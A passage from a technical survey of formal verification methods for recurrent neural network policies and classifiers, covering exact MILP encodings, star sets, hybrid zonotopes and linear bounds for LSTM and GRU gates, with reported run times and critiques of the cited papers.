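The encoding grows linearly with the number of steps, but the time needed to solve it can grow faster. Each step adds a binary variable for every unstable ReLU, so the number of combinations can multiply at every step. For memoryless policies, the 2018 paper proves that deciding whether a loop can reach a given set in a fixed number of steps is NP-complete. Memoryless policies are a special case of recurrent ones, so the problem is at least as hard in general for recurrent policies.

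### Using cheap bounds to remove cases

Hosseini and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables by first running the fast, approximate box method described earlier, which they call bound propagation through time. If the last box meets the requirement, they have a proof and need no solver. If it doesn't, the result is "unknown", but the boxes still give a range for the input of every neuron at every step.

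These ranges simplify the exact problem. If a neuron's input can never be negative, its ReLU always passes the input through, and y = z replaces the four constraints. If the input can never be positive, the output is always zero. Either way, the binary variable is no longer needed. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. The method stays exact because the ranges contain every reachable value, so no run uses the removed piece of the ReLU.

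The small recurrent network from the discussion of infeasible memories shows both stages. With its two inner neurons written out separately, it reads

```
y1  = ReLU(−a + b)
y2  = ReLU(a + b)
z_t = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z_{t−1}),     z_0 = 0
```

with new inputs a and b between 0 and 1 at every step. Suppose the requirement is that z never exceeds 2 during the first three steps. Interval bounds let z grow by 1 at each step, as described earlier, so they prove the requirement for two steps and fail at the third.

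Linear bounds are somewhat tighter. For inputs between 0 and 1, y1 is at most ½(b − a + 1) and y2 equals a + b, so y1 − y2 is at most ½ − 1.5a − 0.5b, which never exceeds 0.5. If the verifier still keeps only an interval for z between steps, the upper bound grows by 0.5 per step. This proves the requirement for four steps but not for the fifth, where the bound reaches 2.5.

The exact encoding of three steps has nine ReLUs, and hence nine binary variables with 512 combinations. The intervals show that a + b is never negative, so y2 = a + b at every step. Three binary variables disappear, which leaves 64 combinations. The first step then has two cases, according to which input is larger:

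```
b ≥ a:    z_1 = ReLU( (b − a) − (a + b) ) = ReLU(−2a)     = 0
b < a:    z_1 = ReLU( 0 − (a + b) )       = ReLU(−a − b)  = 0
```

Since z_1 is always zero, the second and third steps start exactly as the first did, so the requirement holds for all three.

### Run times on the lunar lander

The most direct comparison of the three methods uses the lunar lander mentioned earlier, whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The policy observes the craft's position and tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, but no velocities, so memory is useful. It either fires one of three engines or does nothing. Wind makes the plant's response uncertain. Hosseini and colleagues ran the same 30 tilt queries with each method and stopped any query that reached 10,000 seconds. The table gives the range of times, in seconds, over the three tilt limits.

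| Step | RNSVerify (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | With bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Removing the repeated copies made the largest difference. At step 5, the recursive encoding was about 100 times faster than RNSVerify, which exceeded the time limit in every later case. At step 10, the recursive encoding has 640 recurrent ReLUs, while 55 copies of the two layers would have 3,520.

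The gain from bounds and adaptive splitting is smaller than Hosseini and colleagues suggest. They describe it as around an order of magnitude at larger steps, but their figures show a factor of 3.5 to 4 at step 10, and 1.3 to 1.7 from step 4 to step 8. Only the seven early cases settled by the boxes alone ran more than ten times faster. The benefit grew over time, although the boxes widen and might be expected to fix fewer neurons. Perhaps this is because each neuron fixed in an early step removes a larger share of the search as the search expands. They do not report how many neurons the bounds fixed, so this explanation is hard to confirm.

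Each query covers only one step, so proving that the tilt stays within its limit throughout the first ten steps takes ten queries, with a total run time of 18 to 26 minutes for each limit. Run times for the 2025 method rose by about 50 to 60 per cent per step between steps 5 and 10. If that rate continued, a single query would reach the 10,000-second time limit around step 17 on a workstation with 16 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory.

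Hosseini and colleagues also verified loops with two and four agents that move in a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks. Each agent had its own recurrent policy with two layers of 8 units, so four agents together had as many recurrent units as the lander's policy. The two requirements, which concerned only the first agent, were that it reaches some landmark and stays there, and that it keeps returning to landmarks. None of these queries could be settled using the boxes, and the exact solver's run time grew almost exponentially with the horizon, which went up to nine steps.

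The two formulas in this test were probably swapped in print. As printed, the verdicts mean that the agent reaches a landmark and stays there but does not keep returning to one. That is impossible because, with equal time windows, staying at a landmark also satisfies the requirement to return.

### The plant in the proof

A MILP can encode only piecewise linear functions, which consist of finitely many linear pieces. These include ReLUs, maxima, absolute values, limits on a motor's torque and the choice of the highest-scoring action, but not sines, exponentials or products of two unknowns. Gated networks such as the LSTM contain sigmoids and products, so they must be approximated first. Hosseini and colleagues note that their general formulation covers LSTMs, but all the recurrent policies in their experiments are plain recurrent networks.

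Most plants also need approximation. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine in the pendulum's equations, then encoded those networks like any others. RNSVerify approximated its pendulum in the same way. Hosseini and colleagues used piecewise-linear approximations for all the nonlinear plants in their 2025 tests.

None of these guarantees includes the approximation error, because the constraints contain no term for it. The 2018 definition allows any measure of error, such as the average difference over a sample of points, which does not limit the worst case. The 2025 paper calls the restriction to piecewise-linear systems insignificant because an approximation can be as precise as one likes, but it states no error bound for the approximations it used. A result of "true" for the lander is therefore a proof about a piecewise-linear approximation,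 which may differ from the original simulation by an unstated amount.

Small approximation errors can matter within a few steps. In the pendulum's equations, gravity changes the velocity by 15 sin θ per second, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. Suppose the approximation of sin θ is wrong by 0.005 in the same direction at every step. The velocity then gains an error of 0.00375 per step, and after eight steps the angle is wrong by about 0.0068 radians, not counting the pendulum's own tendency to amplify deviations. This exceeds the strictest angle limit in the 2018 tests, which was π/500, or about 0.0063 radians. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that the error grows with the number of steps, so longer horizons need finer approximations. Finer approximations usually have more pieces, which add binary variables to every step.

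There is a standard repair. If the error of the approximate plant f̂ is at most ε everywhere in the region studied, the verifier can use

```
x_{t+1} = f̂(x_t, u_t) + w_t,     with every component of w_t between −ε and ε
```

and let the solver choose w_t freely. Every run of the original plant is then also a run of the encoded one, so a proof carries over. The 2023 and 2025 methods already allow a plant with several possible next states, so this would fit them without any change to the algorithms. The cost is completeness for the original plant, because the solver may find a violation that depends on errors the approximation never makes.

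Rounding in the solver can also cause errors. Solvers calculate with limited precision and accept values for a binary variable that are only close to 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and M is 10,000, the constraint y ≤ z + Mδ can be off by 0.1 when δ should be zero. The 2018 paper states that rounding could in theory produce invalid results but reports no such case in its experiments. A smaller M reduces the risk, and the ranges from bound propagation can be used to choose one for each neuron.

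## Propagating sets of states without unrolling

Set propagation passes the starting set through the network and the plant one step at a time and stores the reachable set at each step. Each stored set can be used to compute the next one and to run any number of safety checks, whereas a query to an exact encoding settles one requirement at one step without computing a reachable set. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes write every coordinate in terms of shared coefficients, which preserves the relation between plant and memory that boxes lose.

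### Star sets

A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v_1 to v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients a = (a_1, …, a_m) that multiply those vectors. In the general form that *NNV3* (2026) gives, it is

```
Θ = { c + a_1 v_1 + … + a_m v_m :  P a ≤ q }
```

A box is a star set with one basis vector per coordinate and every coefficient between −1 and 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron can also be written as a star set.

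An affine map x → Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wv_i, and leaves the constraints alone. Cutting the star with a half-space h·x ≤ g does the reverse. The centre and vectors stay the same, and the list of constraints grows by one:

```
(h·v_1) a_1 + … + (h·v_m) a_m  ≤  g − h·c
```

Both operations take little computation. *NNV* (2020) notes that they are harder on an ordinary polyhedron, which stores its constraints in the state space itself.

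Affine maps and cuts are enough to pass a star through a ReLU. If a unit's input cannot be negative anywhere in the star, the star stays as it is. If the input cannot be positive, an affine map sets that coordinate to zero. If the input can have either sign, the unit is unstable, and the verifier cuts the star in two where the input is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged, and sets the coordinate to zero in the other part. The verifier determines which case applies from the coordinate's range over the star, which it can compute with two linear programs or estimate more quickly but more loosely from the ranges of the coefficients.

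The one-neuron controller with a stored position shows how this works. Its plant moves from x to x − ½ ReLU(2h − 1), where h is the position one step earlier. It starts with x = h anywhere in [0, 2], and positions at or below −1.2 are unsafe. One coefficient, the starting position s, describes everything:

```
start     (x, h) = (s, s)         for s from 0 to 2

step 1    (x, h) = (s, s)         for s from 0 to 0.5
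          (x, h) = (0.5, s)       for s from 0.5 to 2

step 2    (x, h) = (s, s)         for s from 0 to 0.5
          (x, h) = (1 − s, 0.5)   for s from 0.5 to 2
```

The neuron splits the star at s = 0.5 in the first step. In the second step its input is s again, and neither star splits because each already lies on one side of 0.5. The lowest position is 1 − 2 = −1, which is safe, whereas separate ranges for x and h gave −1.5. From then on h never exceeds 0.5, so the neuron outputs zero and the position stops changing.

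### Carrying the hidden state forward

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, applied star sets to recurrent layers with ReLU units. They compute the set of hidden states H_t from the previous set H_{t−1} and the set of new inputs X_t:

```
H_t = ReLU( (W_h H_{t−1} + b) ⊕ W_x X_t )
```

The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of an element of one set and an element of the other. For two stars, it adds the centres and keeps the basis vectors and constraints of both. The star at step t therefore still contains the coefficients of every earlier input and every constraint that earlier ReLUs imposed on them. This records the dependence between successive hidden states without copying the network, but the star grows with each step. With 40 numbers per input, it has 800 coefficients after 20 steps.

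A Minkowski sum treats the new input as independent of the hidden state. This is correct for the problem Tran and colleagues study, in which a classifier reads a prescribed sequence while noise alters each input separately. It would be wrong in a closed loop, where the next observation results from the same history as the hidden state. For the two-variable loop, the Minkowski sum of the ranges of x and −0.5m is [−1.5, 1.5], which gives the same false alarm as boxes did. *NNV* avoids this for closed loops by defining plant state and control through one common set of coefficients. A recurrent policy's observations and hidden state would need to share coefficients in the same way.

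The exact version is more precise but can produce many more stars. Each unstable ReLU can split every star that reaches it, so n hidden units can produce up to 2^(Tn) stars after T steps, and p ReLU outputs can raise this to 2^(Tn+p). The number of constraints in each star grows only linearly with T.

Tran and colleagues measured the actual growth on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer. They took 25 fixed inputs, repeated each one at every step, allowed noise of up to 0.01 in each component, and checked whether the network would still identify the same speaker at the last step. The table gives the number of stars in the output set and the run time for three of the inputs.

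| Steps | Input 2 | Input 1 | Input 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (0.01 s) | 2 (0.01 s) | 3 (0.05 s) |
| 10 | 1 (0.02 s) | 4 (0.05 s) | 34 (1.21 s) |
| 15 | 1 (0.02 s) | 12 (0.17 s) | 377 (19.17 s) |
| 20 | 1 (0.02 s) | 40 (0.62 s) | 4,181 (377.53 s) |

Ten of the 25 inputs still gave a single star at 20 steps, while input 24 took about 60 per cent of the total time. Its star counts were Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.62 per step. This growth is well below the worst case, in which the count at least doubles each step, but it is still exponential. If the trends in star count and running time continued, 30 steps would produce about 514,000 stars and take around 40 hours.

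At 20 steps the exact method was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify, the unrolling tool. Its results also contradicted those of RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz that replaces the recurrent network with a feedforward over-approximation. RnnVerify had reported this small network as robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon up to 20 steps, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. When they raised the noise limit to 1, a hundred times the original, RnnVerify still reported all 25 as robust. They do not identify the cause. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so their claim is easier to test than RnnVerify's.

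### One star instead of thousands

To keep the number of stars from growing, the over-approximate version encloses both pieces of an unstable ReLU in a triangle. If the input z lies between α and β, with α negative and β positive, the output y becomes a new coefficient with three constraints:

```
y ≥ 0        y ≥ z        y ≤ β (z − α) / (β − α)
```

The result is always a single star. In the one-neuron loop, the neuron's output is at most 1.5s in each of the first two steps, so the position after two steps is at least s − 0.75s − 0.75s = −0.5s, which is never below −1. This bound is as good as the exact one because both outputs are still expressed in terms of the same s.

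In larger networks the slack adds up, and the verifier returns "unknown" where the exact version would return a proof or a counterexample. Tran and colleagues tested this on six speaker-recognition networks with 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers, five feedforward layers of 32 units and 20 outputs. A relaxation factor controls how much computation the tool uses to estimate each unit's range. At 0 the tool solves linear programs for every unstable unit, and at 1 it uses only quick estimates. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, and the average time.

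| Recurrent units | RnnVerify | Stars, factor 0 | Stars, factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.3 s) |
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 + 2 | 15 (14 s) | 18 (14 s) | 15 (0.3 s) |
| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.4 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Adding a second recurrent layer increases verification time far more than adding units to the first. Verification took 11 seconds with eight units in one layer and 509 seconds with four units in each of two layers. Tran and colleagues claim speed-ups of 100 to 5,000 times over RnnVerify. On the two-layer network at this horizon, however, their tighter setting was almost 200 times slower than RnnVerify, though it proved 13 more cases.

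Intermediate settings do not always help either. On the same network at 15 steps, a factor of 0.5 took 114 seconds and proved 17 of the 25 cases, while a factor of 0 took 70 seconds and proved all 25. Looser ranges probably made more units count as unstable, and each unstable unit adds a coefficient and three constraints.

Of all 2,850 queries, which covered 2 to 20 steps, the star method proved 2,463 at factor 0 and 1,978 at factor 1, while RnnVerify proved 2,191. The counterexamples make RnnVerify's figure a doubtful baseline. All of these results concern the open-loop robustness of networks with at most eight recurrent units.

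A later variant, the sparse star, takes less storage. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, removes basis vectors that depend on others and stores only the nonzero entries of the constraint matrix. Users can also have the tool discard coefficients according to their depth in the calculation, which makes the set looser. The paper tests an LSTM and a GRU that classify handwritten digits, over sequences of two steps. Sparse stars proved the most cases when linear programs computed the ranges. The bound-propagation tool auto_LiRPA matched them for small noise but proved fewer cases than sparse stars as the noise grew. The paper quantifies memory savings only for an image classifier, where a related format needed 39 megabytes instead of 590, so the savings are weak evidence about long recurrent sequences.

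### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores both pieces of a split ReLU in one set. Besides continuous coefficients ξ_i between −1 and 1, it has binary coefficients η_j that can only be −1 or 1, and equality constraints tie the two kinds together:

```
Z = { c + G ξ + H η :  −1 ≤ ξ_i ≤ 1,  η_j = −1 or 1,  A ξ + B η = d }
```

The columns of G and H are the continuous and binary generators. Each choice of values for the binary coefficients gives a convex, possibly empty piece, so k binary coefficients can describe up to 2^k pieces without listing them. The two stars at step 1 of the one-neuron loop fit into one hybrid zonotope with a single binary coefficient. This saves storage, but a solver still has to search through the pieces by solving a MILP to decide whether the set touches an unsafe region.

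In the method of Zhang and Xu, each unstable ReLU adds 4 continuous generators, 1 binary generator and 3 constraints. A short construction gives the same counts. For an input z between α and β, write

```
z = q − p                          output y = q
p + p' = −α (1 − η) / 2            p, p' between 0 and −α
q + q' =  β (1 + η) / 2            q, q' between 0 and β
```

If η = 1, p must be zero and the output equals the input. If η = −1, q must be zero, the input is −p and the output is zero. The four continuous coefficients are p, p', q and q', each rescaled to [−1, 1]. The three constraints are the two equations containing η and the equation setting q − p equal to the input from the previous layer. A stable unit needs none of these coefficients or constraints because it acts as a linear map. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) had already found the same counts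 for feedforward networks.

### Keeping pairs from the same start

Zhang and Xu treat the closed loop as one recurrent network by replacing the plant with a recurrent network, stacking it with the controller's, and feeding the output x_{t+1} back in as the next input. At step t, each layer takes as input its own hidden state from step t − 1 and the new output of the layer below. Both vectors depend on the same initial state x_1, so their sets cannot be combined with a Minkowski sum.

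The hidden-state-pair set contains only the pairs that a single x_1 can generate. The constrained product computes this set with almost no computation because the algorithm goes through the layers and steps in order and only appends coefficients and constraints. The older set's lists of coefficients and constraints are therefore the beginnings of the newer set's lists. To form the pair, the algorithm pads the older generator matrix with zeros, stacks the two matrices, and keeps only the longer list of constraints. An ordinary product would give each set its own copy of the coefficients, which could then take different values.

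For one layer at one step, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Form the hidden-state-pair set with the constrained product.
2. Apply the weights W_h and W_x and the bias.
3. Bound each unit's input with CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds.
4. Add the generators and constraints for each unstable ReLU.
5. Keep the outputs as the layer's new set of hidden states.

The result stays exact even if the bounds in the third item are loose. At worst, loose bounds misclassify a stable unit as unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary coefficient. Computing exact ranges would require solving two MILPs per unit.

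Zhang and Xu describe this as avoiding unrolling, and the algorithm never builds the large feedforward network. But the set at step t contains a binary coefficient for every unstable ReLU in all the steps so far. The recursive encoding of Hosseini and colleagues grows in the same way. The advantage of the set representation is that one calculation can be reused for many starting sets and requirements.

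### Reading the set in both directions

After each step, the algorithm pairs every initial state x_1 in a chosen domain with the current state x_t it leads to. These pairs (x_1, x_t) form the state-pair set S_t. The forward reachable set of a starting set X_1 contains the second state of every pair whose first state is in X_1. The backward reachable set of a target region contains the first state of every pair whose second state is in that region, which gives every initial state in the domain that ends up there at step t.

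For the one-neuron loop, the pairs of starting position and position two steps later are

```
(s, s)        for s from 0 to 0.5
(s, 1 − s)    for s from 0.5 to 2
```

Suppose the requirement is stricter than before and the position must stay above −0.5. The forward set runs from −1 to 0.5, so the requirement fails, but an engineer cannot tell from this set which starting positions cause the failure. The backward set of the region at or below −0.5 is [1.5, 2], so restricting the starting positions to values below 1.5 would fix the problem.

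A backward set can also show how far a safe region extends. Vincent and Schwager (2025) compute a related set, the region of attraction, which contains the states from which the system settles. They do this for learned models of a pendulum and a van der Pol oscillator, building up the set from the regions on which the network is affine.

Zhang and Xu recommend forward sets for proving safety. Computing them requires a state-pair set only over X_1, while a backward calculation usually starts from the whole state domain, where more ReLUs are unstable. Checking for an overlap takes one MILP per step in either direction. Backward sets are more useful after a proof fails, when they provide the initial states of the unsafe runs.

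Because Zhang and Xu's hidden states start at zero, their backward sets identify the dangerous plant states only for a controller that has just started. A memoryless controller would not have this restriction. To warn of danger during operation, a monitor would need backward sets of plant state and memory together, with the initial memory as extra dimensions of the domain.

### Limiting the binary coefficients

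Since binary coefficients make the MILPs hard to solve, Zhang and Xu let the user limit their number to N_b. The algorithm first computes bounds α and β on the input of every unit at every step. It then gives each unstable unit a score of −αβ/2, the area of the triangle enclosing its two pieces. The N_b units with the highest scores keep their exact form. For the others, the binary coefficient may take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the two pieces into the full triangle. The neuron in the one-neuron loop, with inputs from −1 to 3, has a score of 1.5.

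A larger N_b never makes the reachable set bigger, and the set is exact once N_b reaches the number of unstable units. With N_b = 0, the method uses the same triangle relaxation as the over-approximate stars. N_b limits only the binary coefficients. Each relaxed unit still adds five continuous generators and three constraints, so the set's representation keeps growing with the horizon.

The area is a rough guide to what a unit contributes, because it ignores the weights that later layers apply to the unit's output. Zhang and Xu call it a heuristic and say that other rankings would fit the same scheme. Tran and colleagues also rank units by area to choose where to solve linear programs. However, their formula, ½β(β − α), measures a larger triangle. For inputs from −0.1 to 10, it gives 50.5, while the triangle that encloses the ReLU has an area of 0.5. The two rankings can therefore favour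 quite different units.

### Two small examples

Zhang and Xu's first example is a double integrator, a mass on a line whose controller sets its acceleration. The original controller uses model-predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of future actions at every step and carries out the first. A single recurrent layer of 10 units imitates the whole loop of plant and controller. Zhang and Xu plot the forward set at step 5 for five values of N_b but do not give the sets' sizes. The set shrinks as N_b rises, as the theory requires.

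The second example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with two positions, two velocities and a force on each cart. A recurrent layer of 4 units imitates the plant at intervals of 0.1 seconds, and another of 8 units imitates a model-predictive controller. The starting set is a box:

| | First cart | Second cart |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | −1.5 to −1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Starting velocity | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
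| Unsafe position | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Unsafe velocity | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.36 to −0.28 |

The total number of unstable ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2 to 5. At step 5, the exact state-pair set over this box has 40 continuous generators, 9 binary generators and 27 constraints, which allows at most 512 combinations of binary values. With N_b = 2 there are 4 combinations, and the plotted sets are visibly larger but contain the exact ones. The initial state counts as step 1, so the calculation covers four transitions, or 0.4 seconds.

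Zhang and Xu then computed the backward set of the unsafe region at step 5 and used it to construct the unsafe runs. They define these runs as sequences in which each state follows from the one before, but in the example they write them as an ordinary product of the sets at each step. That product also includes sequences that combine states from different runs, so it is an overestimate in the same way that boxes are.

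It is hard to judge how much computation the method needs, because Zhang and Xu report no run times. Their largest loop has 12 recurrent units and covers four transitions without disturbances, whereas the lunar lander loop of Hosseini and colleagues has 64 units and covers ten steps with wind.

### When the plant is also a network

Exact here means exact for the combined network. Zhang and Xu give no bound on the difference between the plant network and the real carts, so an exact reachable set for the combined network may miss states that the carts can reach.

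A large difference is likely because the plant network does not receive the current state. In their formulation it is x_{t+1} = π_dyn(u_t), a recurrent network whose only input is the control. Any information it retains about positions and velocities must be in its hidden state, which starts at zero in every run. The four starting values can therefore affect the first transition only through the two forces that the controller commands. Two starting states that lead to the same forces would have the same successor, which is not true of real carts.

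The numbers in the example are further evidence of this. To get from the starting set to the unsafe region, the first cart must travel at least 0.9 units in 0.4 seconds, at an average speed of 2.25. Its speed is at most 0.5 at the start and 0.12 at the end, so the controller would have to accelerate it hard and brake it again within four control steps. Rescaled data could also explain these numbers. The implementation must also differ from the printed equations, which apply a ReLU to the output and so rule out the negative velocities in the unsafe region.

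Sanfelice shows in *HyRNN* that, for a class of plants that mix continuous motion with jumps, one can construct a recurrent network whose solutions approximate the plant's to any desired precision over a bounded horizon. This does not close the gap, because the theorem establishes only that such a network exists, and a particular trained network still needs its own error bound.

Given such a bound, a hybrid zonotope can include the error as a disturbance, as in the exact encodings. This adds one continuous generator per state variable at every step and no binary generators. The bound is harder to find for a recurrent plant model than for the piecewise-linear plant models of the exact encodings. A recurrent model's prediction depends on all the controls so far, so the bound must hold for every history that can occur within the horizon. The error of a piecewise-linear model depends only on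 the current state and control, so bounding it over a region is enough.

Neither of Zhang and Xu's examples needed a network to represent the plant, because the double integrator and the carts are linear systems, and a hybrid zonotope can be propagated exactly through a linear map. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* uses the linear plant directly, with a feedforward controller in the loop. The constrained product should allow the same with a recurrent controller, since the plant state and the hidden states would share their coefficients, but Zhang and Xu do not try this in either example.

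## Bounding the gates of LSTM and GRU networks

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so exact encodings and set methods can represent a ReLU recurrent layer without error. Gated networks can't be split into linear pieces this way. At each step, an LSTM unit's update contains three products of the form σ(x)·y or σ(x)·tanh(y), where x is the input to a gate and y is a cell state or the input to the candidate. A GRU unit's update also contains three products.

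Each product xy is a curved surface over the plane of x and y. Smaller patches of the surface are flatter but still curved, so no finite number of linear pieces reproduces it exactly. A verifier for a gated network therefore has to enclose each surface in a simpler shape, which also contains points off the surface. A layer of 32 LSTM units running for 7 steps contains 672 such products.

### One LSTM cell by intervals

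The simplest enclosure is an interval for each quantity. Take a single LSTM unit and suppose that the input to every gate stays between −1 and 1. The three sigmoid gates then lie between 0.269 and 0.731, and the candidate content lies between −0.762 and 0.762. The new content that enters the cell at each step is the input gate times the candidate, so it lies between −0.557 and 0.557. If the old cell state is at most C in size, the new one is at most

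```
0.731 C + 0.557
```

Starting from zero, this bound grows to 0.557, 0.964, 1.26 and 1.48 over the first four steps. It converges to 0.557/0.269 = 2.07, the solution of C = 0.731C + 0.557.

If the forget gate can reach 0.99 and everything else is unchanged, the bound grows to 5.3 after 10 steps and 35 after 100, and eventually levels off near 0.557/0.01, or 56. An LSTM needs a forget gate close to 1 to remember for a long time, so networks built for long memory have loose interval bounds.

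The unit's output can't blow up in the same way, because it is a gate times a tanh and always stays between −1 and 1. Its bound is 0.708 when the cell state is at most 2.07 and 0.731 when the cell state is at most 56, so the output bound gives almost no information about the cell state.

The cell state can reach 56 if the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate all stay at their separate extremes indefinitely. In a real cell, all three are computed from the same observation and hidden state. A trained unit might retain its memory by opening the forget gate and closing the input gate, whereas the interval calculation assumes both are open.

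A GRU's new hidden state is z·h + (1 − z)·n, where z is the update gate, h the old state and n the candidate. Because this is a weighted average, it never exceeds 0.762 with the ranges above and an initial state of zero. An interval calculation that treats z and 1 − z as unrelated allows both to be 0.731 at once, and gives a bound of 2.07 again. A verifier can easily avoid this by bounding the average as a single function. In an LSTM, the forget and input gates need not sum to 1.

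### Two planes around one product

Linear bounds keep some of the relations that intervals lose. For a product f(x, y), a verifier looks for a plane below the surface and a plane above it:

```
A x + B y + C  ≤  f(x, y)  ≤  A' x + B' y + C'
```

Both inequalities must hold over the whole rectangle of values that x and y can take. The verifier then uses backsubstitution, substituting these bounds back through the network until they depend only on the network's input. A formula gives the best bounding lines for a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, but there is no such formula for the best bounding planes of these products.

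In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) find a lower plane in two stages. They first pick 100 random points in the rectangle and solve a small linear program for the plane that lies below the surface at all of them and as close to it as possible on average. This plane may still rise above the surface between those points, so they find where it does so by the most and lower the whole plane by that amount. They only need to check the corners of the rectangle and the points where certain derivatives are zero, so the correction is exact up to rounding and the plane is sound.

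Their example is a cell with two units and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2. Every gate of the first unit receives x, and every gate of the second receives 0.5x + 1. The memory starts empty, so each unit's cell state is c = σ(·)·tanh(·) and its output is h = σ(o)·tanh(c), where o is the input to the output gate. The task is to prove that the second unit's output, h₂, always exceeds the first's, h₁. Direct calculation shows that it does, by at least 0.10, with the smallest margin at x = 1.2.

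For h₂, the linear program gives the lower plane

```
h₂ ≥ 0.04 o + 0.46 c + 0.01
```

with o between 0.4 and 1.6. (The printed range for c, −0.79 to 0.62, must be a slip. The equations give about 0.23 to 0.77, and the plane is valid on that range but not on the printed one.) The plane nearly touches the surface where o and c are smallest, and lies 0.11 below it where both are largest. After backsubstitution, the bound on h₂ − h₁ is −0.11, so the proof fails.

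The plane with the least average slack isn't necessarily the best one for the proof. Ryou and colleagues compute four more planes, each fitted to sample points from one triangular part of the rectangle but valid on all of it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so they adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the final margin. The result is

```
h₂ ≥ 0.10 o + 0.58 c − 0.11
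```

This plane is looser where o and c are small, but it is only 0.04 below the surface at the other corner, which corresponds to x = 1.2, where the margin is tightest. With similar changes to the other bounds, the guaranteed margin rises to 0.01 and the proof succeeds.

### The first methods for gated networks

The two-plane idea comes from *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019). The method searches for each plane by gradient descent, propagates the bounds from the output back to the input, and uses binary search to find the largest noise level at which the network provably keeps its answer. In the main test, the network classifies handwritten MNIST digits, reading one strip of the image per time step. The table gives average noise limits per pixel for LSTMs with 32 units. The last column is the smallest noise with which an attack changed the answer, so the true limit lies between the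 proven limit and that value.

| Time steps | Certified | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The gap widens from 13-fold to 32-fold as the sequence gets longer. On a server with 16 GPUs, the calculation took about 4 hours per 1,000 images for four steps and a day for 14 steps.

Ko and colleagues also certified time steps one at a time, with no noise on the others. In a test on pen strokes, later points tolerated more noise than earlier ones, which they attribute to late points having less influence on the digit's shape. Ryou and colleagues saw the same pattern with image strips but attributed it to the verifier, because slack in the bounds at an early step carries through every later one. A certified limit alone can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters for a controller because an engineer might want to know which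 old readings are actually dangerous.

Cert-RNN (Du and colleagues, 2021) encloses values in zonotopes instead. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how it bounds tanh between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord between the ends of the range. Each time it does this, it adds one new coefficient to cover the distance between the lines. It bounds products between two planes in a similar way. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues) credits Cert-RNN with tighter bounds than POPQORN.

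These lines move further apart as the input range widens. For inputs between −1 and 1 they are 0.16 apart, and for inputs between −2 and 2 they are 0.57 apart. For the cell state of up to 56 in the interval example, they are 1.9 apart, which is nearly the full range of tanh, 2. The linear bounds then preserve almost none of the relation between the cell state and the output, and the method does little better than intervals.

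*RNN-Guard* tightens the zonotope by intersecting it with a second one, which raised the certified share by a factor of up to 2.18. Zhang and colleagues designed it for noise in every time step at once. They prove that robustness to such noise implies robustness to noise in any single step, but not the reverse. This matters for a controller because sensor noise affects every reading. They describe earlier certified methods as limited to one noisy step, which is too harsh, because POPQORN's main test already perturbs every step.

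### What linear programs made possible

Ryou and colleagues' tool, Prover, was faster than POPQORN and gave tighter bounds. On an LSTM with 32 units and 7 steps, with noise in the first step only, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. That comparison used only ten images. The table shows a larger test on 100 digits, with noise of up to 0.01 in every pixel of every step.

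| Steps | Units × layers | Single planes | Weighted planes | Time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 × 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 × 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 × 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 × 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 × 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Increasing the sequence length worsens the results most. Going from four steps to seven lowers them by 28 percentage points even with weighted planes, while quadrupling the number of units only increases the time taken. Adding layers worsens the results with single planes but not with weighted ones, possibly because more layers mean more weights to adjust.

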